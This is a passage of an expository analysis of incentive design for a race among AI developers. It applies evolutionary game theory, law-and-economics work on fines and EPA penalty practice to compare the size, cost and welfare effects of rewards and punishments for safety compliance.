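Here ω is the target share of cooperation, N is the number of players and β is the selection intensity. The term δ is a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's, which is negative in these games, so −δ is the payoff gap. The first term is a margin added to that gap. The margin is zero for a target of one half and grows without limit as the target approaches 100%.

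In the long run, the ratio of the time the population spends cooperating to the time it spends defecting is e^(β(N − 1)(θ + δ)). Setting this ratio equal to ω/(1 − ω) and taking logarithms gives the formula for θ. A target of ω = 0.9 therefore means that everyone cooperates about 90% of the time and everyone defects the rest of the time, not that nine players in ten cooperate at any given moment. A designer who fears a single catastrophe may want a much higher target.

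Take a public goods game with ten players who meet in groups of five. Each contribution costs 1, and the pot triples. The payoff gap is 2/3, larger than the 0.4 that a contributor loses directly, because in so small a population a defector also meets slightly more contributors than a contributor does. For a target of 0.9, the required incentive is:

| Selection intensity (β) | Margin | Payoff gap | Required incentive (θ) |
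|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.44 | 0.67 | 3.11 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

In the formula, the required incentive falls as β rises for any target above one half, although Duong and Han describe the opposite effect in their text. They suggest estimating β from behavioural experiments, but an estimate applies only to payoffs on the same scale.

Raising the target adds relatively little to the required incentive. At β = 1, going from 90% to 99% raises the incentive from 0.91 to 1.18. A smaller population adds more, because the margin is inversely proportional to N − 1. With five players and β = 0.1, the margin alone is 5.5, which is a reason for caution in applying such results to a handful of laboratories.

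In the race, the payoff gap varies with the mix of players, but the derivation uses only the sum of the gaps over every possible mix. The formula therefore still gives the long-run share if the average gap replaces −δ. This average is 20.5 for 100 developers in the running example. The results below use a selection intensity of 0.01.

| Incentive | Long-run share of time spent safe |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.4% |
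| 18 | 8% |
| 20.5 | 50% |
| 23 | 92% |
| 25 | 99% |

An incentive about three quarters of the necessary size has almost no effect, while one a fifth larger than necessary has nearly the full effect. A designer who is unsure of the gap should therefore choose a larger incentive, as long as the race is clearly in the dilemma region.

A high long-run share of safe developers may also take too long to arrive. At a selection intensity of 0.1, an incentive of 20.7 is enough for 90% safety in the long run. But if everyone starts out unsafe, the first safe developer is still at a disadvantage of about 10, and its strategy has less than one chance in a billion of taking over. An incentive of 31 raises that chance to about one in eight. If the race will end soon, the incentive should be judged against the gap developers face now, which is about 30 if nobody complies.

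All these figures are effects on a developer's payoff, so the provider's spending on each recipient is the whole figure divided by the efficiency. With an efficiency of 2, the effect of 0.91 in the public goods example requires spending 0.46. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that divides only the margin by the efficiency, not the payoff gap, which would give 0.79. But the paper's preceding equation multiplies the whole incentive by its efficiency, so dividing both terms is correct.

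### Punishments that may never come

So far the developer has been certain to receive the incentive. In practice, regulators miss some violations. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats an offender as someone who weighs the expected gain from an offence against the alternatives. For an offender who is neutral towards risk, the expected punishment is the chance of receiving it multiplied by its size. If q is the chance and F the fine, deterrence requires

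q × F > payoff gap.

With a gap of 20 and a one-in-four chance of a fine, the fine must exceed 80. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) gives an example of how small an expected penalty can be. In 1995 the US tax authority audited 1.7% of individual returns, and the usual civil penalty was 20% of the underpayment, so someone who underpaid by a dollar could expect to pay about two cents, including the tax itself.

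Becker's rule favours rare, large fines. Catching more violators takes more inspectors and court time, whereas a larger fine costs society little because it only transfers money between parties. Halving the chance of being caught and doubling the fine leaves the expected punishment unchanged and saves on enforcement. If offenders are risk-neutral, Becker's argument implies a chance close to zero and an enormous fine.

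If offenders like risk, however, a small chance of a large fine deters them less than its expected value implies. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction generally had a stronger effect than the severity of the punishment, which in his framework means that offenders like risk. Those findings concern individuals, and AI companies may differ. Still, a developer willing to accept a 60% risk of losing everything is unlikely to be very cautious about a small chance of a fine.

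Raising a fine may also make it less likely to be imposed. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe, and Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders may put more effort into avoiding detection. If doubling a fine halves the chance that it is imposed, the expected punishment stays the same.

Polinsky and Shavell also describe setting the fine by dividing the harm by the chance of detection. Violators whose gain exceeds the harm go ahead and the others stop, so the regulator does not need to know anyone's gain. In the race, part of the harm falls on the rival. At a setback risk of 0.6, a lone violator gains 10 per round and its safe rival loses about 50, so an expected fine equal to the harm keeps both safe. At a risk of 0.1, the violator gains 86 and its rival still loses 50, so it would pay the fine and carry on, which is better for the two developers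 together. The method is weaker when both developers are already unsafe. At a risk of 0.6, a developer that stays unsafe then gains about 30 and its rival loses about 30, so the developer is indifferent unless the fine also covers harm to outsiders.

### Why fines cannot grow without limit

Polinsky and Shavell show that deterrence falls short whenever the fine needed exceeds the offender's wealth, because an offender cannot pay more than it has. This limit is especially tight in a race, because a developer that suffers a setback loses its gains and may have nothing left to pay the fine.

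Suppose every developer is unsafe and a regulator wants one of them to switch. To close a payoff gap of 30.2 per round over a 67-round race, the expected fine must be about 2,000. Only the 40% of violators that escape a setback can pay, so the actual fine must be about 5,000. An unsafe developer that shares the prize with another ends up with about 5,100, so the regulator would have to be nearly certain of catching it and confiscate almost everything it earned. The next table gives the minimum chance of catching a solvent violator that would be enough if the regulator confiscates all of the violator's earnings from the race.

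| Rival's conduct | Minimum chance of catching a solvent violator |
|---|---|
| Always safe | 16% |
| Even mixture of safe and unsafe | 44% |
| Always unsafe | 98% |

Rare, large fines can therefore help keep a safe population safe, but they cannot by themselves start compliance if the violator's only assets are its winnings. Large companies have other assets, so they can pay larger fines. Start-ups may not, and if they are fined early, they have not yet won anything to pay with. Polinsky and Shavell recommend adding prison sentences only after fines have reached their maximum, because prison costs society more.

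The limit also favours fining developers for skipping precautions rather than only after an accident. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a substandard chemical tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. A $1 million fine that is sure to be imposed for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million fine after a rupture, and the owner is more likely to be able to pay it. The difference is even greater in the race model, because the accident itself wipes out the violator's gains. A fine that applies only afterwards therefore adds no deterrence unless the developer has other wealth.

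Mistakes also limit fines, because compliers may have to pay them. If a regulator imposes a fine F on violators with probability q and on compliers with probability e, complying reduces the expected fine by (q − e)F, which must exceed the gap. With q at 0.5, e at 0.1 and a gap of 30, the fine must exceed 75, compared with 60 if compliers were never fined. With a fine of 75, a safe developer expects to lose 7.5 per round to mistaken fines, several times what its precautions cost. If compliers are as likely to be fined as violators, a fine of any size gives no incentive to comply.

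A fine deters less the later it is paid. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year values a fine of 100 due in five years at 62 today, so the fine must be about 1.6 times as large to have the same effect as an immediate one. Investors in a race may discount much more heavily. A developer that expects winning to put it beyond the regulator's reach would ignore a late fine.

### Estimating the gap

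Regulators in other fields already estimate how much violators gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually bases a civil penalty on the seriousness of the violation and the economic benefit to the violator (EPA 1996). The EPA Science Advisory Board divides that benefit into costs the violator delayed, costs it avoided and any illegal competitive advantage. A company gains such an advantage if, for example, it saves on pollution control, undercuts competitors that comply and takes some of their market share.

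The EPA uses a computer model called BEN to calculate the delayed and avoided costs. According to the EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models*, BEN requires the cost of compliance, the dates of the violation and of compliance, and the date the violator will pay. But the EPA's *Enforcement Economic Models* says that none of the agency's standard models covers illegal competitive advantage. In the race example, the avoided cost is 1 per round and the gap is between 10 and 30, so a penalty based only on costs would miss at least nine tenths of the gap.

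The incentive must offset what an AI developer expects to gain by skipping safety work. That gain is the money saved, plus the increase in its chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first, minus the expected loss from the added risk of a setback. Suppose being first is worth $50 billion, and skipping a three-month safety evaluation saves $20 million, raises the developer's chance of finishing first from 30% to 34%, and adds a one-percentage-point risk of losing the prize to an accident if it does. The better odds are worth $2 billion and the added risk costs $170 million (1% of 34% of $50 billion), so the developer expects to gain about $1.85 billion. The evaluation's $20 million cost is about 1% of that.

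The change in the odds is the hardest of these figures to find. Internal schedules can show how long a precaution takes, and the price companies pay for earlier access to computing power gives some idea of how much they value a month. Asking developers is less reliable, since they have a reason to overstate the gap if their answer determines a reward and to understate it if it determines a fine. A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number, and the incentive should be large enough for the upper part of that range unless over-regulation is a serious concern.

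Some incentives can be recognised as too weak before they are applied, and a penalty tied to the cost of compliance or to one period's revenue is probably one of them in a short race. In the first model of Han and colleagues, with a 50% chance of detection, losing a round's income when caught costs a lone violator an average of at most about 1.2 per round, compared with a gap of 10.

The clearest sign that an incentive is too weak is that a developer pays its fines, keeps skipping precautions and stays in the lead. It is also a sign of weakness if only developers with little chance of winning accept the reward, because their gap is smaller than the leaders'. If compliance spreads at first but collapses when one competitor pulls ahead, this suggests that the incentive is between the gap against safe rivals and the gap against unsafe ones. A lack of response to a small increase is harder to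 interpret, because the effect depends on the starting level. In the race example, raising the incentive from 10 to 15 has almost no effect on long-run behaviour, while raising it from 18 to 23 changes behaviour almost completely.

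## Working out what the incentive will cost

A provider rewards every developer that complies but punishes only those that do not. The cost of an incentive therefore depends on its size and on how many developers do and do not comply. Suppose nine of ten developers comply, the incentive is 31 per round, and the provider spends one unit for each unit of effect. Rewards then cost 279 per round and punishments cost 31. If only one developer complies, rewards cost 31 and punishments cost 279.

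Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017), in *Carrots vs. Sticks*, derive a majority rule from this. If rewards and punishments cost the provider the same per unit of effect, rewards are cheaper when fewer than half of the targets comply. If the unit costs differ, rewards are cheaper when

unit cost of reward / unit cost of punishment < violators / compliers.

At 90% compliance, a reward must therefore cost less than a ninth as much per unit as a punishment. Cash rewards are unlikely to meet that condition, because the provider pays them in full, whereas the violator pays a fine and the provider covers only the expense of imposing it.

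Mistakes make punishment less attractive. Suppose 90% of developers comply. If the provider misjudges 10% of compliers and 10% of violators, it punishes 18% of developers instead of 10%. Rewards are then cheaper if one reward costs less than 22% of what one punishment costs, up from 11% without mistakes.

A provider could in principle raise the incentive until every target complies. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest explain that the provider may not know what compliance costs each target, so it can't tell which targets should comply or how large an incentive each one needs. In a race, the developers most likely to win probably have the largest payoff gap, and they may be the last to comply.

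### The expected cost of a change in behaviour

The number of compliers changes while the incentive is in place. Duong and Han therefore add up the cost over a whole episode of imitation. An episode starts with a single complier among violators or a single violator among compliers, each equally likely, and ends when everyone behaves alike. With an efficiency of 1, the expected costs are

reward: E_r = θ × Σ (expected steps with i compliers) × i

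punishment: E_p = θ × Σ (expected steps with i compliers) × (N − i),

where N is the number of players and the sums run from i = 1 to i = N − 1. In each step, one developer compares itself with another and may copy it, and the provider pays or punishes everyone who qualifies.

The case of three developers is small enough to work out by hand. While behaviour is mixed, either one or two of them comply. In the donation and public goods games the payoff gap is constant, so whether one or two comply, the next change is towards compliance with the same probability p and away from it with probability q = 1 − p. A change occurs with probability 2/9 at each step, so each visit to a state lasts 4.5 steps on average.

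Suppose the episode starts with one complier. The number rises to two with probability p, and from there it falls back to one with probability q. The chance of returning to the start is therefore pq, which gives 1/(1 − pq) expected visits to the state with one complier and p/(1 − pq) to the state with two. An episode that starts with two compliers is the mirror image. Averaging the two starts and multiplying by 4.5 gives

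steps with one complier: 2.25(1 + q)/(1 − pq)

steps with two compliers: 2.25(1 + p)/(1 − pq).

A reward goes to one developer in the first state and two in the second. A punishment falls on two in the first state and one in the second. The expected costs are therefore

reward: 2.25θ(4 + p)/(1 − pq)

punishment: 2.25θ(4 + q)/(1 − pq).

| Probability that the next change is towards compliance (p) | Cost of reward | Cost of punishment |
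|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1θ | 12.1θ |
| 0.5 | 13.5θ | 13.5θ |
| 0.9 | 12.1θ | 10.1θ |
| Almost 1 | 11.25θ | 9θ |

The probability p is one half when the incentive equals the payoff gap. Below the gap, violators are more common during the episode and reward is cheaper, while above it compliers are more common and punishment is cheaper. Duong and Han prove this for a population of any size, provided that reward and punishment are equally efficient. A designer who wants most developers to comply has to set the incentive above the gap, so punishment is the cheaper choice.

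Duong and Han also give bounds that hold for both kinds of incentive:

(N²θ/2)(H + 1/(N − 1)) ≤ E ≤ N(N − 1)θ(H + 1),

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). With three developers the cost lies between 9θ and 15θ, and with 100 it lies between about 25,900θ and 61,200θ. A designer who knows only the population and the size of the incentive can therefore estimate the cost of an episode to within a factor of about 2.4. Under very strong selection, an incentive above the gap costs about 30,900θ as a reward and 25,900θ as a punishment in a population of 100. On this measure, then, punishment saves only about 16%.

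### When a larger incentive costs less

A larger incentive raises each payment, but it can also shorten the period in which behaviour is mixed. Developers switch back and forth for a long time when p is one half, but soon all comply when p is near 1. Under strong selection, a small increase in the incentive can move p from one half to near 1, and the total cost may fall.

Duong and Han show that this happens only above a critical selection intensity,

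β* = F*/gap,

where F* depends on the number of players and on whether the incentive is a reward or a punishment. For rewards, F* is 10.93 with three players and 3.15 with 50. At or below β*, total cost never falls as the incentive grows. Above it, in populations of up to 100, the cost rises, falls and then rises again. Duong and Han expect the same pattern in larger populations but have not proved it.

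Their algorithm for the cheapest sufficient incentive runs as follows.

1. Calculate the payoff gap.
2. Use the minimum-incentive formula to find θ₀, the smallest incentive that reaches the target level of cooperation.
3. Calculate β*. If β is no greater than β*, choose θ₀.
4. Otherwise find θ₂, the incentive at the bottom of the dip in cost.
5. If θ₂ is no greater than θ₀, choose θ₀. If it is greater, compare the total costs of the two and choose the cheaper.

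For rewards with three players, the calculation uses u = p/q and the function

F(u) = (u + 1)(5u + 4)(u² + u + 1) / (u(4u² − 2u − 5)) − ln u.

F* is the lowest value of F(u) where the denominator is positive. To find the dip, the designer solves F(u) = β × gap, takes the largest solution u₂, and sets θ₂ = gap + ln(u₂)/β. (Duong and Han print half this denominator, but their value of 10.93 requires the version given here.)

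In their example, three players play a donation game in which helping costs 1 and gives the other player 1.8. The gap is 1.9. With a selection intensity (β) of 10, β × gap is 19, well above 10.93, so the cost has a dip.

| Target | Smallest sufficient reward (θ₀) | Its total cost | Reward at the dip (θ₂) | Its total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% cooperation | 1.85 | 23.6 | 2.16 | 25.6 |
| 70% cooperation | 1.94 | 26.4 | 2.16 | 25.6 |

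For a target of 25% cooperation, the smallest sufficient reward is the cheapest. For a target of 70%, a reward of 2.16 costs the provider 3% less than a reward of 1.94 and raises cooperation above 99%. With 50 players and selection clearly above the critical intensity, the reward at the dip in the cost curve is the cheapest for practically every target between 1% and 99%.

The AI race example probably has no such dip. Its average gap is about 20, and Han and colleagues use selection intensities of 0.01 and 0.1, so β × gap is 0.2 or 2, both below 3.15. The comparison is rough because the gap in a race varies with the number of compliers. However, Duong and colleagues found the same rise, fall and rise in simulations of a prisoner's dilemma with a varying gap. Uncertainty about the gap is still a better reason to exceed the minimum than any saving from a dip.

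### The bill after everyone complies

These cost functions exclude any spending after all developers behave alike. But if everyone complies, a reward provider must keep paying them all, while a punishment provider has nobody to punish and pays for little beyond monitoring. With three developers and p at 0.9, rewards cost 12.1θ before everyone behaves alike. Full compliance then costs 3θ per step, so four more steps nearly double the total.

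Duong, Durbac and Han (2024), in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*, acknowledge that the measure suits an intermediate timescale, long enough for a strategy to take over but too short for anyone to try a new one. Over longer periods, the assumption that half of all episodes start among violators is also unrealistic, because if the incentive works, nearly all start with one violator in a compliant population.

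The 2025 paper by Duong and colleagues corrects the starting point by weighting each kind of episode by how often it occurs in the long run. Under very strong selection, an incentive larger than every gap then costs N²θ per episode as a reward and N²θ/(N − 1) as a punishment. With 100 developers, the reward costs 10,000θ and the punishment about 101θ, so punishment costs 1/99 as much as reward instead of 16% less. This calculation still leaves out the periods in which everyone complies.

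Those periods are easy to include if experiments are rare, because all developers then almost always behave the same way. A provider of rewards pays all N developers for the share of time they are safe, and a provider of punishments punishes all N for the share of time they are unsafe. The table applies this to the race example with 100 developers, a selection intensity of 0.01 and an efficiency of 1.

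| Incentive | Share of time spent safe | Average cost of rewards per round | Average cost of punishments per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 1,490 |
| 18 | 8% | 140 | 1,660 |
| 20.5 | 50% | 1,025 | 1,025 |
| 23 | 92% | 2,120 | 180 |
| 25 | 99% | 2,470 | 30 |

The two costs still cross where the incentive equals the average gap, but they differ far more on either side. The table also shows that too small a reward costs little because hardly anyone claims it, whereas too small a punishment is expensive because the provider keeps imposing it on developers who do not change. Rewards are expensive when they succeed, so a budget that covers the early rounds may be far too small later.

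One way to limit the cost of rewards is to pay them only while compliers are scarce. In the 2024 paper, Duong and colleagues examine the extreme case, in which the provider rewards a complier only if there are no others. To reach the same long-run level of cooperation, the reward must be N − 1 times as large, or 99 times for a population of 100. The total cost never falls as the reward grows, and under very strong selection it becomes infinite once the reward exceeds the gap. This happens because a violator imitates the lone complier, the reward stops, one of the two goes back to violating, and the reward starts again. A provider can reduce a reward as compliance spreads, but if it withdraws the reward while the gap remains, it may keep paying lone compliers indefinitely.

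Rewards can also increase the number of recipients. *Carrots vs. Sticks* gives the example of a task that costs an agent $90. Under a $100 punishment for not doing the task, an agent that complies ends up $90 poorer, which discourages entry. Under a $100 reward, it ends up $10 richer, which attracts entrants. In a race, a generous reward for safety could draw in developers who would otherwise have stayed out, and paying them would add to the cost.

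### Threats that a provider can reuse

An unused punishment is cheap only if developers believe the provider could carry it out, so the provider needs some capacity in reserve. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005), in *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect*, argue that this reserve can be small. When an agent complies, the provider can use the same punishment to threaten someone else, whereas a reward is gone once paid.

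Suppose three developers race against each other with the payoffs of the running example, and a regulator can impose only one punishment of 31 per round. The regulator publishes the order in which it will inspect them and announces that it will punish the first violator it finds. The first developer on the list would bear the whole punishment, and its gap is at most 30.2, so it complies whatever the others do. The second can predict this and knows that it would be the first violator found, so it complies too, and the third complies for the same reason. The threat of one punishment is therefore enough to make all three comply, and the regulator never has to carry it out.

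A reward of 31 for each developer would cost 93 per round. The provider could tailor the rewards, since each developer's compliance narrows the gap for the next, but it would still have to pay just over 30, 20 and 10, or about 60 in total. In Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's model, where every agent has the same cost of compliance, the rewards for n agents must add up to n times the single punishment that has the same effect.

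This works only if the agents know the order of inspection and one of them bears the whole punishment. If the regulator instead divides the punishment equally among violators, three unsafe developers lose about 10 each. That is less than the 30 each would give up by being the only one to become safe, so all three can remain unsafe. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest show that, under such a sharing rule, universal violation stops being an equilibrium only when the punishment is as large as everyone's combined compliance costs.

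The effect also disappears if agents can act together, since they could all violate and compensate whoever is punished. A handful of AI laboratories could coordinate more easily than the citizens of a country. In the dilemma region, however, they would have no reason to agree to violate, because each of three developers earns 51 if all are safe and 31 if all are unsafe. An agreement among them would therefore support the regulator's aim.

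Coordination is a greater problem when the regulator wants to protect outsiders from a risk that developers would jointly accept. At a setback risk of 0.1, each developer earns about 18 more if all are unsafe than if all are safe. The largest gap at that risk is 86, so a punishment of 87 would deter any developer acting alone. But five developers would together gain about 92 by violating, which is enough to compensate the one that is punished.

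To reuse a threat against the same developer, a regulator must be able to punish it throughout the race. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest describe a criminal who threatens to destroy a $100 painting unless its owner pays $90, and who returns the next day with the same demand. An owner who expected the second visit would do better to lose the painting than pay twice. Similarly, a developer that expects to give up 30 in every round would rather accept a single punishment of 31 if the regulator could not punish it again.

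Rewards need a reserve too, especially if the provider gives them at random to save money. In the 2017 chapter, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest imagine ten agents, each with a 10% chance of being inspected and, if found to be complying, paid $1 million. A provider that always inspects exactly one agent needs $1 million in reserve. If it instead decides at random for each agent separately, it may have to pay all ten, so its promise is fully credible only with $10 million in reserve.

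Cheap enforcement is not always desirable. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest note that reusable threats make harmful rules cheaper to enforce as well as useful ones. A successful threat costs a regulator in an AI race almost the same whether or not it is needed, so the regulator cannot detect over-regulation from its budget.

### Adjusting the incentive as compliance spreads

Duong and Han assume in their cost functions that the incentive stays constant. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2019), in *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation*, instead calculate how a provider should vary it over time. They use optimal control theory, a method for finding the cheapest way to steer a changing system to a chosen state.

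In their model, a very large population plays the public goods game in groups of n. The provider gives each group a fund of n × u, which it divides either among the contributors as a reward or among the others as a punishment. It wants to raise the share of contributors, x, from a starting level to a target. Wang and colleagues measure cost as half the square of the fund, added up over time, so a short burst of spending costs more than the same amount spread out. The best levels of u are

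reward: u = 2 × gap × x / (1 − (1 − x)ⁿ)

punishment: u = 2 × gap × (1 − x) / (1 − xⁿ).

Here the gap is c(1 − r/n), where c is the cost of contributing and r is the factor that multiplies the pot. Both formulas give each recipient an average incentive of twice the gap, so cooperation spreads equally fast under either.

With groups of five, a contribution cost of 1 and a pot that triples, the gap is 0.4, and raising cooperation from 50% to 99% costs 68.57 with rewards and 7.79 with punishments. Rewards cost more here because the provider has to reward a growing majority as cooperation spreads, which takes a larger fund, while the fund needed for punishments shrinks because fewer people remain to be punished.

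The squared measure exaggerates punishment's advantage. Without squaring, the provider spends about 39 on rewards and 13 on punishments along the same path, so rewards cost three times as much as punishments, rather than almost nine times. But the model includes the cost of the punishment fund even for groups with no violators. If the provider paid only when it had someone to reward or punish, it would spend about 39 on rewards and 7 on punishments.

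Wang and colleagues find that punishment is cheaper than reward from almost any starting point. This follows from a symmetry in their formulas. The fund needed to reward contributors when they make up 10% of the population equals the fund needed to punish violators when contributors make up 90%. If the target is 99% cooperation, the two methods therefore cost the same when cooperation starts at 1%. Punishment is cheaper from any higher starting point, and reward is cheaper from any lower one. The calculation ends when cooperation reaches the target, so it too leaves out the cost of continuing to reward compliers.

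### Counting everyone's payoff

A designer who cares about society as a whole should also count how an incentive affects its recipients. A reward costs the provider money but benefits the developer, so some or all of the expense is a transfer. A punishment costs the provider money and makes the developer worse off. Nguyen and colleagues measure social welfare as the total payoff of all players minus the provider's spending.

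| Efficiency | Provider's spending on an incentive of 30 | Change in welfare from each reward | Change in welfare from each punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | +15 | −45 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | −60 |
| 0.5 | 60 | −30 | −90 |

The table leaves out any gain from better behaviour. It also assumes that no one gains what the punished party loses. This fits a delay or a loss of access, but a fine gives the provider revenue, so most of the fine is a transfer too.

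Nguyen and colleagues compare rewards and punishments that have the same effect on the recipient's payoff. If both are equally efficient, reward gives at least as much welfare at every size when its efficiency is at least

(N − 2) / (N + 2(N − 1)H).

When reward and punishment are equally efficient, the threshold is 0.11 for three players and 0.09 for 100. With 100 players, reward therefore gives more welfare even if the provider loses nine tenths of the money in delivering it. If the efficiencies differ, more efficient punishment raises the threshold, but never above about 0.54 with 100 players. In one of the paper's examples, rewards with an efficiency of 0.3 give more welfare at every size when punishment has an efficiency of 0.45, but not when it has an efficiency of 0.6.

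In their calculations, it is often best not to punish. To find cases where punishment was worthwhile, they used a donation game in which helping gives the other player 25 times what it costs the helper. This is almost the opposite of the ranking by provider cost.

The result depends heavily on adding up welfare only while behaviour is mixed, as in the earlier cost functions. With three players and a reward efficiency of 1, each complier adds the same amount to welfare, so the total is proportional to 2.25(4 + p)/(1 − pq). This is highest, at 13.6, when p is 0.58, and falls to 11.25 as p approaches 1. On this measure, a reward that keeps the population compliant two thirds of the time is better than one that makes compliance permanent, because a stronger reward ends the mixed period sooner and the sum excludes the welfare gained afterwards.

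Adding the uniform periods can reverse the ranking. As an example, the table gives long-run average welfare per player in a donation game with 100 players when experiments are rare. A player who helps loses 1 and the other player gains 2. The selection intensity is 1, and the incentive is 1.1, slightly above the gap of 1.02.

| Efficiency of both incentives | Reward | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
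| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.00 |

Because nearly everyone cooperates in all these cases, punishments are so rare that the damage they do hardly matters, whereas an inefficient reward loses money in every round. The welfare case for rewards is therefore strongest when a reward is worth at least as much to developers as it costs the provider, or when some developers will still not comply.

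The incentive that is best for welfare can also differ from the cheapest one that reaches a target. If a reward has an efficiency above 1, each payment creates value, so larger rewards than the target requires are better for welfare in Nguyen and colleagues' model. Welfare in the model eventually rises without limit as the reward grows. This result depends on efficiency staying the same at any scale, which is unlikely in a real programme.

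Nguyen and colleagues find that when rewards are inefficient, the best choice is either no incentive or one whose effect is close to the payoff gap. Meeting a high compliance target may require a larger incentive, which sacrifices some welfare. Above a certain size, a reward reduces welfare overall. In the donation game, that limit is (b − c)/(1 − a) spent per complier, where b − c is the net benefit of one act of help and a is the reward's efficiency. With a net benefit of 1 and an efficiency of 0.8, the limit is 5.

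The same reasoning gives a minimum efficiency for rewards in the race example. Each developer's payoff is about 20 per round higher when everyone is safe than when everyone is unsafe. A permanent reward of 31 is worthwhile only if the amount lost between the provider and the developer is smaller than this gain, which requires an efficiency above 0.61. If the provider can lower the reward to 11 once all developers comply, an efficiency above 0.35 is enough from then on.

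## Choosing between slowing violators and helping compliers

The incentives costed so far add money to a developer's payoff or take it away, while the peer incentives that Han and colleagues study change the developer's speed.

The model includes two kinds of developer besides the always-safe and always-unsafe ones. Both are always safe themselves. A punisher lowers an unsafe rival's speed by s_β, while a rewarder raises a safe rival's speed by s_β, and each loses s_α of its own speed when it does so. These changes begin in the second round and don't grow if the rival repeats its conduct.

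The calculations below keep the values of the running example, with a speed advantage of 1.5.

### Slowing an unsafe rival

Suppose first that punishment slows both developers equally, so that s_α = s_β. The unsafe developer stays ahead and still wins, but it takes longer. After the first round it has W − s steps left and advances at s − s_α, so the race lasts

r = 1 + (W − s)/(s − s_α) = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α)

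rounds. That is 67 rounds without punishment and 198 if each developer loses a speed of 1. A longer race spreads the prize over more rounds, which lowers the winner's average payoff. Without market income and the safety cost, the payoffs are as follows.

| Average payoff per round | Against a punisher | Against an always-unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | B/(2W) | 0 |
| Always unsafe | (1 − p_r) × B/r | (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W) |

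The punisher is risk-dominant if the first row adds up to more than the second. Dividing both rows by B/(2W) gives 1 > (1 − p_r)(2W/r + s), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

The published formula has 2Wr instead of 2W/r, but the inequality before it requires the division. With no punishment, r is W/s and the threshold is 1 − 1/(3s), the upper boundary of the dilemma region. As s_α approaches s, the race's length grows without bound and the threshold falls toward 1 − 1/s, the lower boundary.

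| Speed each developer loses | Length of the race in rounds | Risk above which the punisher is risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.125 | 264 | 0.56 |
| 1.4 | 986 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | Endless | 0.33 |

Han and colleagues conclude that if punishing slows the punisher as much as its rival, the punisher should slow the rival as much as it can. A punisher that gives up a speed of 1 or more makes no progress, so from that row down it sacrifices its whole project.

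The conclusion depends on counting payoffs per round. The slowed developer wins the same prize with the same probability, but later. If the prize can be won only once and keeps its value, equal slowing has no effect until it stops the rival completely. The punisher is then risk-dominant only above a risk of 0.67, the same threshold as without punishment.

Punishment has a much stronger effect if it lets the safe developer overtake. For that, the punisher must keep moving and its rival must lose more speed than it does, by roughly the original gap:

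s_β − s_α > s − 1.

With a speed advantage of 1.5, punishment must slow the violator by over 0.5 more than it slows the punisher. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses s_α = 0.3 for the punisher and s_β = 1 for the violator as its example of effective punishment that dents the punisher's own speed only slightly. The punisher then advances at 0.7 and the violator at 0.5. The punisher finishes in 142 rounds and takes the whole prize, worth 70 per round, while the violator gets only its market income. This works whether or not payoffs are averaged, because the prize goes to the punisher instead of the violator.

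### Speeding up a safe rival

Two rewarders help each other, so each advances at 1 + s_β − s_α. They finish together and share the prize, which is worth B(1 + s_β − s_α)/(2W) per round to each. Against an unsafe rival, a rewarder gives no help and wins nothing, just like an always-safe developer. It is therefore risk-dominant over unsafe development if 1 + s_β − s_α > 3s(1 − p_r), or

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

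If a rewarder gives up a speed of 1.5 to add 3 to its rival's, two rewarders each advance at 2.5. Each earns 125 per round from the prize instead of 50, and the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. But the threshold does not fall if the recipient gains no more speed than the giver loses. Punishment, by contrast, lowers the punisher's threshold even when it slows both sides equally.

Rewarders also lose to safe developers that accept their help and give none. In this example, such a developer advances at speed 4 and takes the whole prize, worth 400 per round, so always-safe developers quickly displace rewarders. The threshold of 0.44 marks when rewarders have an edge over unsafe developers, but not whether the safe developers who replace them can resist being displaced by unsafe ones.

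A reward exchanged only between safe developers makes them finish sooner, but a safe developer facing an unsafe rival gets no help and still loses the prize. If the prize can be won only once, two safe developers who reward each other share the same prize as two who don't, and the threshold is 0.67 however large the reward is.

### Why neither strategy lasts

In a population where everyone is safe, punishers have nobody to punish and earn exactly what always-safe developers earn. The population can therefore drift by chance from punishers to always-safe developers, who never punish. Unsafe developers can then spread because nobody slows them down. If the risk is above the punisher's threshold, punishers have an advantage over these unsafe developers, and the cycle starts again.

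With rewards, the cycle runs from unsafe developers to rewarders, then to always-safe developers, and back to unsafe ones. Rewarders are rare at any given time because always-safe developers replace them so quickly. Han and colleagues describe rewarders as a catalyst because they enable the shift away from unsafe development and then disappear.

The next table shows the long-run share of time that a population of 100 spends in unsafe development. It uses the paper's payoffs with a setback risk of 0.75 and a selection intensity of 0.01. Without incentives, the share is 96%.

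| Cost in own speed (s_α) | Effect on the rival's speed (s_β) | Unsafe with punishers | Unsafe with rewarders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.2% | 46% |
| 1 | 1 | 49% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 31% | 20% |

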